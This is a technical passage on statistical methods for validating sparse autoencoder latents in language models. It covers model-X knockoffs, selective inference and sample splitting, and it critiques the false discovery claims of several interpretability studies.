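The simplest construction makes this worse. It uses the same $s$ for every latent, with $s = \min(2\lambda_{\min}, 1)$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. One pair of latents with a correlation of 0.99 forces $\lambda_{\min}$ down to 0.01 or less. Every latent then has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its knockoff, even if it has nothing to do with that pair. Candès and colleagues recommend optimising each $s_j$ separately, which takes more computation.

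In the extreme case, the other latents determine latent $j$ exactly. Latent $j$ then adds no information to them, so it satisfies the conditional null for any label. Its only valid knockoff is an exact copy, because $\tilde{Z}_j$ must have the same relation to the other latents as $Z_j$, and that relation fixes its value. $W_j$ is therefore zero, and the filter never flags the latent. This holds for every distribution. Practically all 32,768 pre-activations of the SAE in Enkhbayar's study are determined by the others in this way, so a screen with valid knockoffs would flag almost none of them.

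### Enkhbayar's 129 sentiment latents

Enkhbayar used Gaussian knockoffs on 4,096 film-review texts from SST-2, a standard dataset with positive and negative labels. The study seems to be the first to use knockoffs on SAE latents. Enkhbayar describes it as the first application of knockoffs to interpretability, but *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) had already applied them to the concepts behind an image classifier's decisions.

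Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of 32,768 in an SAE on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, because the covariance estimate needs more samples than latents. This selection didn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the test, but it changes the null hypothesis to "this latent adds no information about the label beyond the other 511". A latent can violate that null just because it correlates with a dropped latent that predicts the label.

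Enkhbayar estimated the covariance matrix from the same texts, added 0.002 to each variance for numerical stability, and used one value of $s$ for all latents, capped at 0.95. The importance scores came from a logistic regression with a sparsity penalty on all 1,024 columns. At $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and the filter flagged 129 latents.

For 129 flags, the rule allows at most 11 latents with $W_j \leq -0.158$, because with 12 the ratio would be $13/129 \approx 0.101$. The published figures are consistent with this limit, though the table lists only the five most negative values of $W$, which run from $-0.445$ to $-0.297$. The counting step therefore looks fine, but several of the conclusions are wrong or unsupported.

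Controlling the FDR at 10% doesn't justify Enkhbayar's suggested claim that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", even if the knockoffs are perfect, because the FDR is an expectation. If 24 null latents have an absolute $W$ of at least 0.158, each is flagged with probability one half, so the list has 12 false positives on average. About 42% of the time it has 13 or more, which is over 10% of 129.

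The claim that the unflagged 75% are noise conflicts slightly with the study's numbers. Of the 512 latents, 332 had a positive $W$, including 203 of the unflagged ones. At most 175 had a $W$ between 0 and $-0.297$. Null latents should split evenly between positive and negative $W$, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 19 by chance. The excess of at least 28 positive latents is weak evidence that the filter missed some relevant ones.

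Enkhbayar also interprets the latents with the most negative $W$ as "actively misleading" patterns that the filter correctly rejected. But a large negative $W$ isn't evidence of anything special about a latent. Half of all null latents should have a negative $W$, and in a sample of several hundred, some of these values will be large. The filter uses the negative values to estimate the number of false flags.

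The study reports a Cohen's $d$ of 1.79 between the $W$s of flagged and unflagged latents as evidence of a clear separation. The threshold alone creates that separation, since cutting any normally distributed list of numbers at its top quarter gives a $d$ of about 2.7 by the same formula. The study's other measure is more informative. The average $W$ of the flagged latents is 5.4 times the average absolute $W$ of the rest, compared with a ratio of about 2 for the normal list. The higher ratio reflects a long upper tail, which could come from real effects or from faulty knockoffs.

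Enkhbayar measured the reported accuracy of 77.4% on the same texts that trained the classifier. The study also attributes this accuracy in one place to a classifier with only the 129 flagged latents and in another to the one with all 1,024 columns. The number of columns matters because an unpenalised linear classifier with 1,024 columns of pure noise would correctly classify about 72% of its 4,096 training texts, while one with 129 such columns would classify about 57% correctly. A penalty lowers both percentages, but only accuracy on new texts would be convincing.

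The study's title asks which features are "real", and Enkhbayar describes the flagged latents as genuine computational patterns. But the filter only compares activations with human-written labels. It doesn't test how Pythia-70M uses those activations. Guo and colleagues prove that such observational evidence doesn't in general determine the effect of an intervention, so even perfect knockoffs would leave the causal null untested. Enkhbayar lists this as a limitation.

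### What a wrong model of the latents can do

The most serious doubt is whether the knockoffs are valid. Enkhbayar mentions a Gaussian surrogate for the distribution of the latents in the abstract, but promises FDR control with "no assumptions about feature independence or normality" in the list of contributions. Model-X knockoffs don't require the latents to follow any particular distribution, but the researcher has to generate knockoffs for the distribution the latents actually have. The third-ranked latent is zero on about 95% of inputs, while a Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero. Swapping the two columns would therefore change the joint distribution, which violates swap exchangeability.

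This need not ruin the analysis, because $W$ depends only on regression coefficients, which may not reflect the difference. Candès and colleagues found that, with 1,500 Gaussian variables and 800 samples, an estimated covariance matrix that was off by nearly 50% gave almost the same FDR and power as the true one. Worse estimates made the filter too conservative. Gaussian knockoffs also controlled the FDR in tests that paired simulated outcomes with real genetic variants, which take only the values 0, 1 and 2.

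Gaussian knockoffs do fail on some other distributions. In *Deep Knockoffs*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018) chose 30 of 100 variables at random for each sample, gave all 30 the same normally distributed value and set the other 70 to zero. The correlation between any two variables is only 0.29, but they are strongly dependent, much like latents that fire together. Gaussian knockoffs did not control the FDR for these variables or for variables with heavy tails. Both experiments had only 200 samples and used a ridge penalty, which spreads weight over correlated variables, so Gaussian knockoffs may do better with Enkhbayar's larger sample and sparsity penalty. In a test with real data on 150 HIV mutations, each either present or absent, Gaussian knockoffs produced only slightly too many false discoveries.

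An example from Candès and colleagues helps explain how the shape of the data can cause a false flag. Let $X_1$ have a standard normal distribution, let $X_2$ equal 1 when $X_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and let the log-odds of the label be $X_1 + X_2$. Since $X_1$ determines $X_2$, the second variable satisfies the conditional null, and its valid knockoff is an exact copy. But the correlation between the two variables is only about 0.80, so the simple Gaussian construction treats the rest of $X_2$ as independent variation and produces a knockoff whose correlation with $X_2$ is about 0.60. With enough data, the regression gives $X_2$ a coefficient near 1 and its knockoff a coefficient near 0, so $W_2$ is clearly positive in every analysis. Pairs of latents that fire on the same texts with different strengths could behave this way.

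*Robust inference with knockoffs* puts a limit on the damage. Let $P_j$ be the true distribution of latent $j$ given the others and $Q_j$ the one that the researcher assumed. For $n$ samples, define

$$\widehat{\text{KL}}_j = \sum_{i=1}^n \log \frac{P_j(Z_{ij} \mid Z_{i,-j})\; Q_j(\tilde{Z}_{ij} \mid Z_{i,-j})}{Q_j(Z_{ij} \mid Z_{i,-j})\; P_j(\tilde{Z}_{ij} \mid Z_{i,-j})}.$$

This measures how strongly the data reveal which column is the original and which is the knockoff. It is zero if $Q_j = P_j$. For every $\epsilon \geq 0$, knockoff+ satisfies

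$$\text{FDR} \leq q\,e^{\epsilon} + P\Big(\max_{j \text{ null}} \widehat{\text{KL}}_j > \epsilon\Big).$$

At $q = 0.1$, the first term is about 0.15 for $\epsilon = 0.4$ and reaches 1 for $\epsilon = 2.3$. Since $\widehat{\text{KL}}_j$ is a sum over samples, a larger sample makes the requirement stricter. Suppose the logarithm of the fraction inside the sum never exceeds $\delta$. Then with probability at least $1 - 1/m$, every $\widehat{\text{KL}}_j$ is at most

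$$\frac{n\delta^2}{2} + 2\delta\sqrt{n \log m}.$$

With 4,096 texts and 512 latents, $\delta$ must be about 0.0012 to keep this below 0.4. The assumed distribution's relative probabilities would have to be accurate to about one part in 800.

A latent has a positive probability of being exactly zero, but the Gaussian distribution assumed for Enkhbayar's knockoffs gives that value probability zero, so $\widehat{\text{KL}}_j$ is infinite. The theorem assumes that the true and assumed distributions cover the same set of values, so it offers no guarantee for the 129 flags.

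The FDR may still be low, because the bound holds for every possible statistic $W$, including one designed to count zeros, and regression coefficients use far less of the data. *Robust inference with knockoffs* proves a partial converse. If $\widehat{\text{KL}}_j$ is at least $\epsilon$ with probability $c$, some selection procedure has an FDR of exactly $q$ under the assumed distribution but at least $q(1 + c(1 - e^{-\epsilon}))$ under the true one, which approaches $2q$ in the worst case. Because this procedure isn't a knockoff filter, the FDR of Enkhbayar's list could still be below 0.1 or well above it.

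More unlabelled text improves the estimate of the covariance matrix, but it doesn't make the latents Gaussian. If they were Gaussian and each were directly linked to at most $r$ others, the bound would become useful with many more than $n\,r\log^2 m$ unlabelled samples, which is about $160{,}000\,r$ in this case. Running Pythia-70M on millions of unlabelled reviews takes little compute. These reviews don't need the same balance of positive and negative as the labelled ones, because, as *On the Construction of Knockoffs in Case-Control Studies* (2018) shows, that balance doesn't affect the distribution of a null latent given the others. *RANK* (2017) proves that, for Gaussian variables, the filter controls the FDR in large samples even when the researcher has to estimate the covariance structure.

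### Checks with artificial labels

A simulation could measure how much the Gaussian approximation matters for these latents. Candès and colleagues proposed this kind of simulation, and Romano and colleagues recommend it as a check on approximate knockoffs. The researcher keeps the real activations and replaces the sentiment labels with artificial ones. For Enkhbayar's data, the researcher would choose 50 of the 512 latents, generate a label for each text from a known function of those 50, draw new knockoffs and run the filter. Every flag outside the 50 is a false discovery. The average FDP over several hundred repetitions estimates the FDR, which should be at most 0.1.

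Some of the artificial labels should depend on whether a latent fires, not only on how strongly it fires. If the log-odds are linear in the 50 latents, the regression has the correct form and the simulation will miss failures like the one with $X_1$ and $X_2$. Shuffling the real labels would also be an easier test to pass, because it makes every latent irrelevant, and Gaussian knockoffs are most likely to fail for a null latent that depends on a relevant one.

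Romano and colleagues also test swap exchangeability directly. One of their tests compares a set of samples $(Z, \tilde{Z})$ with another in which latents and knockoffs are swapped, and counts how often a sample's nearest neighbour comes from the same set. With valid knockoffs this happens half the time. Passing the test would make Enkhbayar's list more credible, though failing it doesn't prove that the FDR is too high, since rough knockoffs sometimes control it anyway.

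Knockoffs are random, so a different random seed gives a different list, and Enkhbayar used only one. When Romano and colleagues redrew the knockoffs 100 times for the HIV data, the selections were quite stable with their own method but not with Gaussian knockoffs. *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026) combines many draws by turning each one into e-values, measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. A standard choice for knockoffs is

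$$e_j = \frac{m \cdot \mathbf{1}\{W_j \geq \tau\}}{1 + \#\{k : W_k \leq -\tau\}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{W_j \geq \tau\}$ is 1 for flagged latents and 0 for others. A single $e_j$ can have an expected value above 1, but over all null latents the expected values add up to at most $m$, by the same inequality that proves knockoff+ valid, and this is enough for e-BH. The researcher averages each latent's $e_j$ over the draws and flags the $k$ latents with the highest averages, for the largest $k$ at which all of them are at least $m/(qk)$. With a single draw, this gives the same list as knockoff+. With many, a latent that only a few draws flag usually drops out. Averaging removes the luck of the draw but not the error in the Gaussian model, which affects every draw.

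### Better knockoffs, groups and resampling

Romano and colleagues trained a neural network to generate knockoffs from a sample and random noise. Training penalises any measurable change in the joint distribution of originals and knockoffs when originals are swapped with their knockoffs. A second penalty keeps the knockoffs from simply copying the originals. These deep knockoffs weren't exact, but they controlled the FDR for both distributions on which Gaussian knockoffs failed. Each network handled 100 variables and trained on 10,000 samples. An SAE would need a larger network that also outputs exact zeros as often as the latents do. This seems feasible because unlabelled text is plentiful.

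No generator can restore power for latents that the others nearly determine, because valid knockoffs of such latents have to be near copies. Testing groups instead of single latents helps. In a study of Crohn's disease with 377,749 genetic variants, Candès and colleagues clustered the variants by correlation and tested one representative of each cluster. Group knockoffs go further by requiring exchangeability only when a whole group is swapped with its copies, so the matrix $D$ can have non-zero off-diagonal entries within each group. For example, if two latents have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and are uncorrelated with all the others, separate knockoffs with a common $s$ have a correlation of at least 0.98 with their originals, but group knockoffs can be independent of the pair.

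A flagged group supports a weaker claim, that at least one of its members adds information beyond the latents outside the group. That is probably the claim a researcher should want for latents A and B in the French example. Finding the groups is the hard part, because latents that divide a concept between them can have correlations near zero, and when hundreds of latents share a few hundred dimensions, a latent may depend on many others without resembling any one of them. Grouping also leaves fewer candidates, and knockoff+ at $q = 0.1$ still has to flag at least ten. *ECKO* (2019), a method for brain scans, combines clustering with several draws of the knockoffs.

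The conditional randomisation test has no such minimum. For latent $j$, the researcher draws $K$ new columns from the distribution of $Z_j$ given the other latents and recomputes the importance score with each. The p-value is

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{new columns that score at least as high as the original}\}}{K + 1}.$$

Candès and colleagues found this test somewhat more powerful than knockoffs when they passed its p-values to BH. It would also suit SAE latents, because the researcher needs only one latent's conditional distribution at a time and could first model whether the latent fires, then how strongly. But if that model is wrong, the p-values are wrong. If the other latents determine latent $j$, every new column is identical to the original and the p-value is 1.

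The main obstacle is computing time. For BH at a level of 0.1 to flag a single latent out of 512, that latent's p-value must be below 0.0002, which takes more than 5,000 new columns per latent and about 2.6 million regressions in total. In a comparison with 600 variables and 400 samples, Candès and colleagues needed about three years of computing time, even with several shortcuts, on 2015 software. The knockoff filter accounted for six hours of that. A researcher could avoid most of the computation by first screening the latents on separate texts.

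*DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) also applies knockoffs to neural networks, but to their inputs instead of their internal latents. It trains a new network on a set of inputs, such as gene measurements, and their knockoffs. The first layer connects each input and its knockoff to a shared unit, with equal starting weights, so that the two compete during training. DeepROCK then looks for interactions, which are pairs of inputs whose joint effect on the output is more than the sum of their separate effects.

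Standard interaction scores did not control the FDR in this setting, even with knockoffs. Chen and colleagues suspect that two inputs that each matter on their own get a high score as a pair whether or not they interact, so pairs that include a knockoff are not a fair comparison. They correct for this by dividing each pair's score by the geometric mean of the two inputs' individual scores. Anyone who replaces regression coefficients with a more elaborate importance score for latents would need to check for a similar bias.

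A researcher could feed SAE latents into DeepROCK and look for pairs that jointly predict sentiment. The flagged pairs would reflect how the network DeepROCK trains relates latents to labels, not the computation inside Pythia-70M.

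## Selective inference when the same data choose and test

The guarantees for BH and knockoff filters assume that the researcher fixed a list of latents before looking at the labels and then tested all of them. In many analyses, the researcher instead searches for a striking latent and tests it on the same texts that made it stand out.

Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 latents, none of them related to a label. Each latent's z-score is the difference between its average activations on texts with and without the label, divided by the standard error of that difference. If the z-scores are independent, the highest averages about 4.1, and a test that isn't corrected for the search gives that latent a p-value of about 0.00004. With 1,000 texts in each group, the latent seems to differ between the groups by 0.18 standard deviations, although its expected difference on fresh texts is zero. Correlations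 between latents lower the expected highest z-score, but it can still be large. If the dictionary behaved like 512 independent latents, the highest z-score would still average about 3.0.

Correcting for the length of a shortlist doesn't account for the search that produced it. Suppose a researcher keeps the 20 latents with the smallest p-values and applies Bonferroni's correction for 20 tests, which gives a cut-off of 0.0025. If all 32,768 latents in the dictionary are null, the 20th smallest p-value is typically about 0.0006, so all 20 latents pass. Correcting for all 32,768 tests accounts for the search only if the researcher searched nothing beyond the dictionary.

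### Choices that nobody counts

The researcher may also have tried four layers, three SAEs, two sets of prompts and three activation thresholds before choosing which version of the screen to report, for a total of 72 versions. If each version independently had a 5% chance of producing at least one false flag, the chance that at least one version did so would be 97.5%. Real versions overlap, so the true figure is lower, but nobody can calculate it from the published analysis. Circuit searches involve similar choices.

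Some choices don't bias the test but still limit what it can find. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation, which tends to exclude latents that fire rarely, however specific they are. An average over all texts doesn't show whether a latent discriminates between labels, although Enkhbayar writes that the criterion favours latents that are "both active and discriminative".

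Researchers usually choose a latent's description last, and they rarely treat it as a choice. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, used SAE latents to analyse survey answers about why somebody had joined a campaign against defunding the police. Public descriptions of the two most significant latents mentioned references to articles and news reports. Carlson then had a language model write new descriptions from the survey answers that activated each latent most. One of the two became "articles linking police defunding to increased violent crime". But all the answers were about this campaign, so the top examples for any latent that responds to articles would probably mention the police. The p-value is evidence about when the latent fires and does not support the narrower description.

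Statisticians use "selective inference" for two responses to these problems. One is to compute a p-value for the chosen hypothesis, conditional on the data having led to that choice. The other is to bound an error rate over the set of hypotheses a procedure selects.

### P-values that allow for the choice

The conditional approach is easiest to see for the latent with the highest z-score. Hold the z-scores of all the other latents fixed, and let $z_{(2)}$ be the highest of them. The chosen latent would have won with any z-score above $z_{(2)}$, so the right comparison is with other values above $z_{(2)}$, not with all possible values. If the z-scores are independent and the winner's is $z_{(1)}$, the one-sided p-value is

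$$p = \frac{P(Z \geq z_{(1)})}{P(Z \geq z_{(2)})},$$

where $Z$ has a standard normal distribution. A winner at 4.1 with a runner-up at 3.9 has a p-value of 0.43. To get below 0.05, the winner would need a z-score of about 4.6.

The general method works for any algorithm that turns data into a hypothesis. Let the data be a vector $X$ with a normal distribution, unknown mean $\mu$ and known covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The algorithm's choice determines a vector of weights $\eta$, and the null hypothesis is $\eta^\top \mu = 0$. For example, the algorithm may pick out a region of an image, and $\eta^\top X$ may be the average brightness in that region minus the average elsewhere. Write $T = \eta^\top X$ and separate the data into two parts:

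$$X = a + bT, \qquad b = \frac{\Sigma\eta}{\eta^\top\Sigma\eta}.$$

The remainder $a$ is uncorrelated with $T$ when $\eta$ is fixed, and for normal variables this makes the two independent. If we hold $a$ at its observed value, the data can vary only along the line $a + bz$. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of all $z$ for which the algorithm would make the same choice on $a + bz$ as it made on the real data. Under the null hypothesis, and given that choice, $T$ has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\eta^\top\Sigma\eta$, truncated to $\mathcal{Z}$. The selective p-value is therefore

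$$p = P\big(|Z| \geq |T_{\text{obs}}| \;\big|\; Z \in \mathcal{Z}\big),$$

where $Z$ now has that mean and variance before truncation. Among all the data sets that lead to a given choice with a true null hypothesis, this p-value falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time. The same is then true on average over all choices.

The hard part is finding $\mathcal{Z}$, because the algorithm may include a whole neural network. We can find it when the network is built from piecewise-linear operations such as ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. We start at one point on the line. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, every value the network computes is a linear function of $z$, so we can solve for the nearest $z$ at which a unit switches. Because the network's scores are also linear within that interval, simple inequalities give the values of $z$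 at which the algorithm's choice changes. We then cross the boundary and repeat this in the next interval. $\mathcal{Z}$ is the union of all the pieces that lead to the observed choice.

Stopping after the first piece gives a valid test with less power. Suppose $T$ has a standard deviation of 1 and an observed value of 2.8, and the algorithm makes the same choice whenever $z$ is between $-1$ and 1 or above 2. The p-value is 0.004 with the full set and 0.11 with only the piece above 2. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023), in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, reduced the computation needed for the full search by calculating how far the unexplored part of the line could raise or lower the p-value. The search can stop once the highest and lowest possible p-values are on the same side of 0.05.

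### Salient regions in images and graphs

Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, applied selective inference to saliency maps, which score each pixel of an image by its influence on a network's classification. Pixels scoring above a threshold form the salient region. For brain scans, the test compared the average pixel value in that region with the average in the same region of a healthy person's scan.

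In one scan without a tumour, an ordinary test of the salient region gave a p-value of 0.00 to two decimal places, while the selective test gave 0.43. In a scan with a tumour, both tests gave 0.00. On images of pure noise with 64 to 4,096 pixels, the selective test kept the false-positive rate to its 5% target, while the ordinary test exceeded it.

Bonferroni's correction also controlled the error rate but had the least power of the valid tests. It has to allow for every region the network could have picked out, and an image with 256 pixels has $2^{256}$ of them, so a region would need to differ from the reference by nearly 19 standard errors to be significant. The selective test detected real signals more often than a version that used only one piece of $\mathcal{Z}$.

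In *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025), Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues extended the method to networks that take graphs as input. They tested 1,000 random graphs in each of several settings, with 32 to 256 nodes and 5 to 20 features per node. The selective test again held the false-positive rate at 5% and had the highest power of the valid tests, whereas Bonferroni's correction almost never flagged anything. They also turned brain-wave recordings into graphs of 280 nodes, one for each of 28 sensors in each of ten time segments. In their examples, selective p-values were small for recordings that contained a response to a stimulus and large for those that did not, while ordinary p-values tended to be small for both.

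Both methods assume that the input is a fixed signal plus normally distributed noise with a known covariance matrix. In simulations by Nishino and colleagues, the false-positive rate stayed close to 5% even when the noise followed several other distributions and when the variance was estimated from the same data.

A bigger limitation for interpretability is that the null hypotheses don't concern whether the network relied on the salient region. A small p-value is evidence only that the input signal differs between that region and its comparison region. Nishino and colleagues stress that their guarantee makes no assumptions about how the network was trained, so the test would be just as valid for regions that a network with random weights picked out.

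### Whether conditional tests could reach latents

Language models pose two technical problems for this approach. Attention layers contain exponentials, so they are not piecewise linear, which Nishino and colleagues name as an obstacle to using their method on graph transformers. This obstacle may be surmountable, since *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024) takes the same general approach to a transformer that classifies images. The harder problem is that a sentence consists of discrete tokens, so there is no natural way to treat it as a signal plus normal noise, as one can with an image's pixel values.

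The closest published work to latents is *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, by Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026). They passed gene measurements through a trained encoder network, grouped the samples by their positions in its latent space, and tested which genes differed between the groups. An ordinary test is misleading here because the algorithm formed the groups from differences in the same data. In simulations with no real groups, repeated 10,000 times per setting, the ordinary test produced false positives more than 5% of the time, while the selective test stayed within that limit. Among 100 genes in samples from low-risk tumours, the selective test found 22 that differed between two groups, compared with about five expected by chance. The p-values still need to be corrected for the number of genes tested.

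However, the hypotheses are about genes, which are the encoder's inputs, and the encoder must be trained on other data. If it were trained on the samples under test, its training would be part of the selection, and the theory does not cover that case.

For an SAE, a researcher could start from the activations instead of the text. With one activation vector per text, $v$ is the average vector for positive texts minus the average for negative ones. Averages over many texts are approximately normal even when single activations are not, and the researcher can estimate the covariance of $v$. If $w_j$ is the encoder direction of latent $j$, the difference in its average pre-activation is $w_j^\top v$, which is linear in $v$. To find $\mathcal{Z}$ for the highest-scoring latent, the researcher would only need to compare it with the 32,767 others along the line. Ranking latents by their activations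 after the nonlinearity would take much more work, because with 4,096 texts the line could cross 134 million switching points, one for each latent on each text.

So the method could probably produce a valid p-value for the marginal null of a chosen latent, but it would not test whether the network uses the latent. It also requires a formula for how the latent was chosen, and there is none when a person reads examples and picks the latents that seem interesting. Conditional tests are most useful when there is only one input, such as one patient's brain scan, and a researcher with thousands of texts has simpler options.

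### Limiting the number of false flags in a dictionary

One approach is to test the whole dictionary and bound the errors among all the resulting flags. Carlson's framework bounds the k-FWER, the probability of $k$ or more false flags, $P(V \geq k)$. With $k = 1$ this is the FWER. A larger $k$ gives more power but allows a few false flags.

The survey data came from an experiment with 1,033 people. Each saw a tweet by somebody who had joined the campaign, and was randomly assigned a version that either did or did not suggest an article as the reason. Carlson ran the participants' explanations through Gemma 2 2B and recorded whether each latent in a layer-12 SAE fired anywhere in each explanation. The analysis covered the 12,005 latents that fired in some explanations but not others. For each one, the null hypothesis was that the wording of the tweet did not change the latent's probability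 of firing.

The cut-off comes from simulated data with the same correlations as the real data. Let $X_i$ be the vector of values that answer $i$ contributes to the 12,005 estimates, and $\bar{X}$ the average of these vectors. Each simulation draws a random number $\xi_i$ from a standard normal distribution for every answer and computes

$$S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\,(X_i - \bar{X}).$$

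The same $\xi_i$ multiplies the values of all the latents, so latents that fire together in the answers also have similar simulated scores. Carlson divided each simulated score by its standard deviation and recorded the $k$th largest absolute value in each of 10,000 simulations. The cut-off is the value that this $k$th largest score exceeded in only 5% of them. An analysis has $k$ or more false flags only if the $k$th largest score among the true nulls exceeds the cut-off, which should happen at most 5% of the time.

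This works however the latents are correlated, as long as the answers are independent of one another. Carlson found two latents with $k = 1$ and 11 with $k = 5$. The two found with $k = 1$ fired about 13 percentage points more often in answers from the group that saw the article as the reason.

Applying Bonferroni's correction to the published test statistics shows what the simulation gained. For 12,005 tests, the correction requires a statistic of about 4.60, and the same two latents pass. A simple version for the k-FWER uses a cut-off of $k\alpha/m$ for every p-value. The expected number of false flags is then at most $k\alpha$, so the probability of $k$ or more is at most $\alpha$. For $k = 5$ this requires a statistic of about 4.26, which only three latents reach. Modelling the correlations therefore made no difference at $k = 1$ but raised the number of flags from 3 to 11 at $k = 5$.

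The guarantee for those 11 is fairly loose. Four of them could be false, an FDP of 36%, without counting as a failure. It is also a guarantee for large samples only. Apart from a factor that depends on the data's tails, the proof needs

$$\frac{k^8\,(\log mn)^5}{n}$$

to be close to zero, where $m$ is the number of latents. For this experiment the ratio is about 1,100 with $k = 1$ and 440 million with $k = 5$. Conditions like this are often far stricter than necessary, so the cut-off may still be accurate, but the theorem can't establish that at this sample size. Rare latents are a particular concern, because the theory requires variances that stay away from zero. Since the experiment assigned the tweets at random, Carlson could check the cut-off by reassigning them at random many times and counting how often five or more latents pass.

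Carlson also applied the framework to 503 answers to the prompt "High inflation is caused by...". The null hypothesis was that a latent never fires in the population's answers, and the procedure rejected it for 818 of 3,915 latents. But the analysis included only latents that fired on at least one answer, and a single firing disproves this null hypothesis, so none of the 818 flags could have been false. The confidence intervals, which allow for up to four wrong intervals in the whole analysis, are more useful. For example, the interval for a latent that Carlson's pipeline described as political commentary shows it firing on between 84% and 94% of answers.

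Carlson argues that a public SAE and an automatic pipeline leave researchers little room to pick favourable results. They do leave less room than composing a list of topics by hand, but Carlson still chose to drop the half of the dictionary that fires most often in general text from the inflation analysis, and to use one layer of one model in both analyses. Carlson recommends announcing such choices in advance, which would prevent researchers from picking them to favour a result, but did not do so for these analyses.

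### Splitting the sample

Sample splitting works even when nobody recorded the choices made during exploration. The researcher explores one part of the data freely, settles on a few claims, and tests them on texts not used in the exploration. The multiple-testing correction then only has to cover the claims tested on those texts.

Splitting the data reduces power when the researcher could have tested everything on the full sample. If a latent's true difference is 5 standard errors in the full sample of texts, a test with Bonferroni's correction for 32,768 latents detects it about 58% of the time. If the researcher instead uses half the texts to choose the top 20 latents and the other half to test them, the latent has about a 54% chance of being chosen and a 70% chance of then passing the test, or 38% overall. But the 58% applies only if the researcher made no other choices. Splitting also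 saves money if the second test is expensive, because only 20 latents need it.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method built around such a split. It is used to find what predicts an outcome, such as which headlines people click on. The SAE is trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts, so the results are about the texts rather than the inner workings of a language model. But the design would carry over to a language model's latents.

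A regression with a sparsity penalty, fitted on the training texts, selects 20 latents that predict the outcome. For each latent, GPT-4o compares texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly and proposes three descriptions, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". The method keeps the description that best separates new strongly activating texts from new weakly activating ones. A smaller model then reads the held-out texts and marks which of the 20 descriptions apply to each. A regression of the outcome on all 20 sets of marks gives the p-values, which are compared with a cut-off of 0.0025.

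| Data | Outcome | Training texts | Validation texts | Held-out texts | Significant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | Which of two headlines got more clicks | 8,800 | 1,000 | 4,400 | 15 of 20 |
| Restaurant reviews | Star rating | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15 of 20 |
| Speeches in Congress | Speaker's party | 114,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 | 15 of 20 |

HypotheSAEs produced 45 significant descriptions out of 60, while the three competing methods that Movva and colleagues tested each produced between 20 and 24. If the p-values are valid, the chance of at least one false positive among the 60 tests is at most 15%.

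The strength of this design is that the final test applies to the description itself. The latent has served its purpose by then, and it doesn't matter how many examples GPT-4o read or how many wordings it tried. Movva and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a description can lose compared with its latent. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts on which the latent fires and texts on which it doesn't, and let $S(\hat{Z})$ be the same difference for the description. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

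$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \leq \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min\big(P(\hat{Z}=0),\, P(Z=0)\big)}.$$

Recall is the share of the latent's firings to which the description applies, and precision is the share of texts matching the description on which the latent fires. The descriptions' F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.84. This suggests a typical bound of at least 0.16, but only roughly, because the score came from comparing strong and weak activations. Of the 15 significant descriptions for headlines, 14 had a difference of 0.16 or less. A strong latent therefore doesn't guarantee a predictive description, so the held-out test is necessary.

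A member of Congress gives many speeches, all with the same party label and often on the same subjects. If one member's speeches are in both the training and held-out sets, the held-out set is not independent of the training set. Even if they aren't, a regression that treats 12,000 speeches as independent overstates the evidence, just as treating tokens as independent does. Splitting the data by speaker and allowing for repeated speakers in the standard errors would solve both problems.

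Data splitting also works for interventions. Guo and colleagues chose sets of latents in several ways, then compared the methods by ablating each set on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by using gradients to predict an intervention's effect had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlations, rank tests or probes. If they had measured the effects on the same prompts that supplied the gradients, the gradient-based method would have had an unfair advantage, because its latents had been chosen for their large predicted effects on those prompts.

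The held-out texts can be used for only one round of testing. If a claim fails and the researcher returns to the training texts for a better one, testing the new claim on the same held-out texts makes them part of the search. Adding texts until a result becomes significant creates a related problem, which e-values can handle.

Data thinning is an alternative when there are too few texts to split, or when a split makes no sense. A latent has a value on every text, so a latent chosen on one half is easy to test on the other. Clusters are more difficult because, as Mizui and colleagues point out, a grouping of one half of the samples doesn't define the same groups in the other half. Thinning instead divides each measurement into two independent parts. If $X$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the researcher draws independent noise $W$ with mean zero and the same variance and computes

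$$X^{(1)} = X + W, \qquad X^{(2)} = X - W.$$

$X + W$ and $X - W$ have the same mean as $X$, and their covariance is $\text{Var}(X) - \text{Var}(W) = 0$, which makes them independent. The researcher can choose a hypothesis with the first and test it with the second. Each has twice the variance of $X$, so the test loses as much precision as it would from halving the sample.

The two parts are independent only if the assumed variance is correct. If the researcher assumes $\sigma^2 = 0.8$ and the true value is 1, the parts have a covariance of 0.2, and some of the chance pattern that guided the choice carries over into the test. The method also assumes a normal distribution. Activations that are almost always zero are far from normal, so thinning them directly would not give independent parts. Thinning averages over many texts is more defensible, but with enough texts to do that, ordinary splitting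 is usually possible and needs fewer assumptions.

### What fresh texts do not renew

Splitting the texts still leaves both parts with the same network and SAE. Testing a latent on another 10,000 texts is like taking more blood samples from one patient, which gives a more precise result for that patient but no information about other people. If a researcher chose a layer and an SAE because they gave the clearest sentiment latent, a held-out test can confirm that this latent tracks sentiment, but it can't show that another language model, or an SAE trained from another random seed, would contain such a latent.

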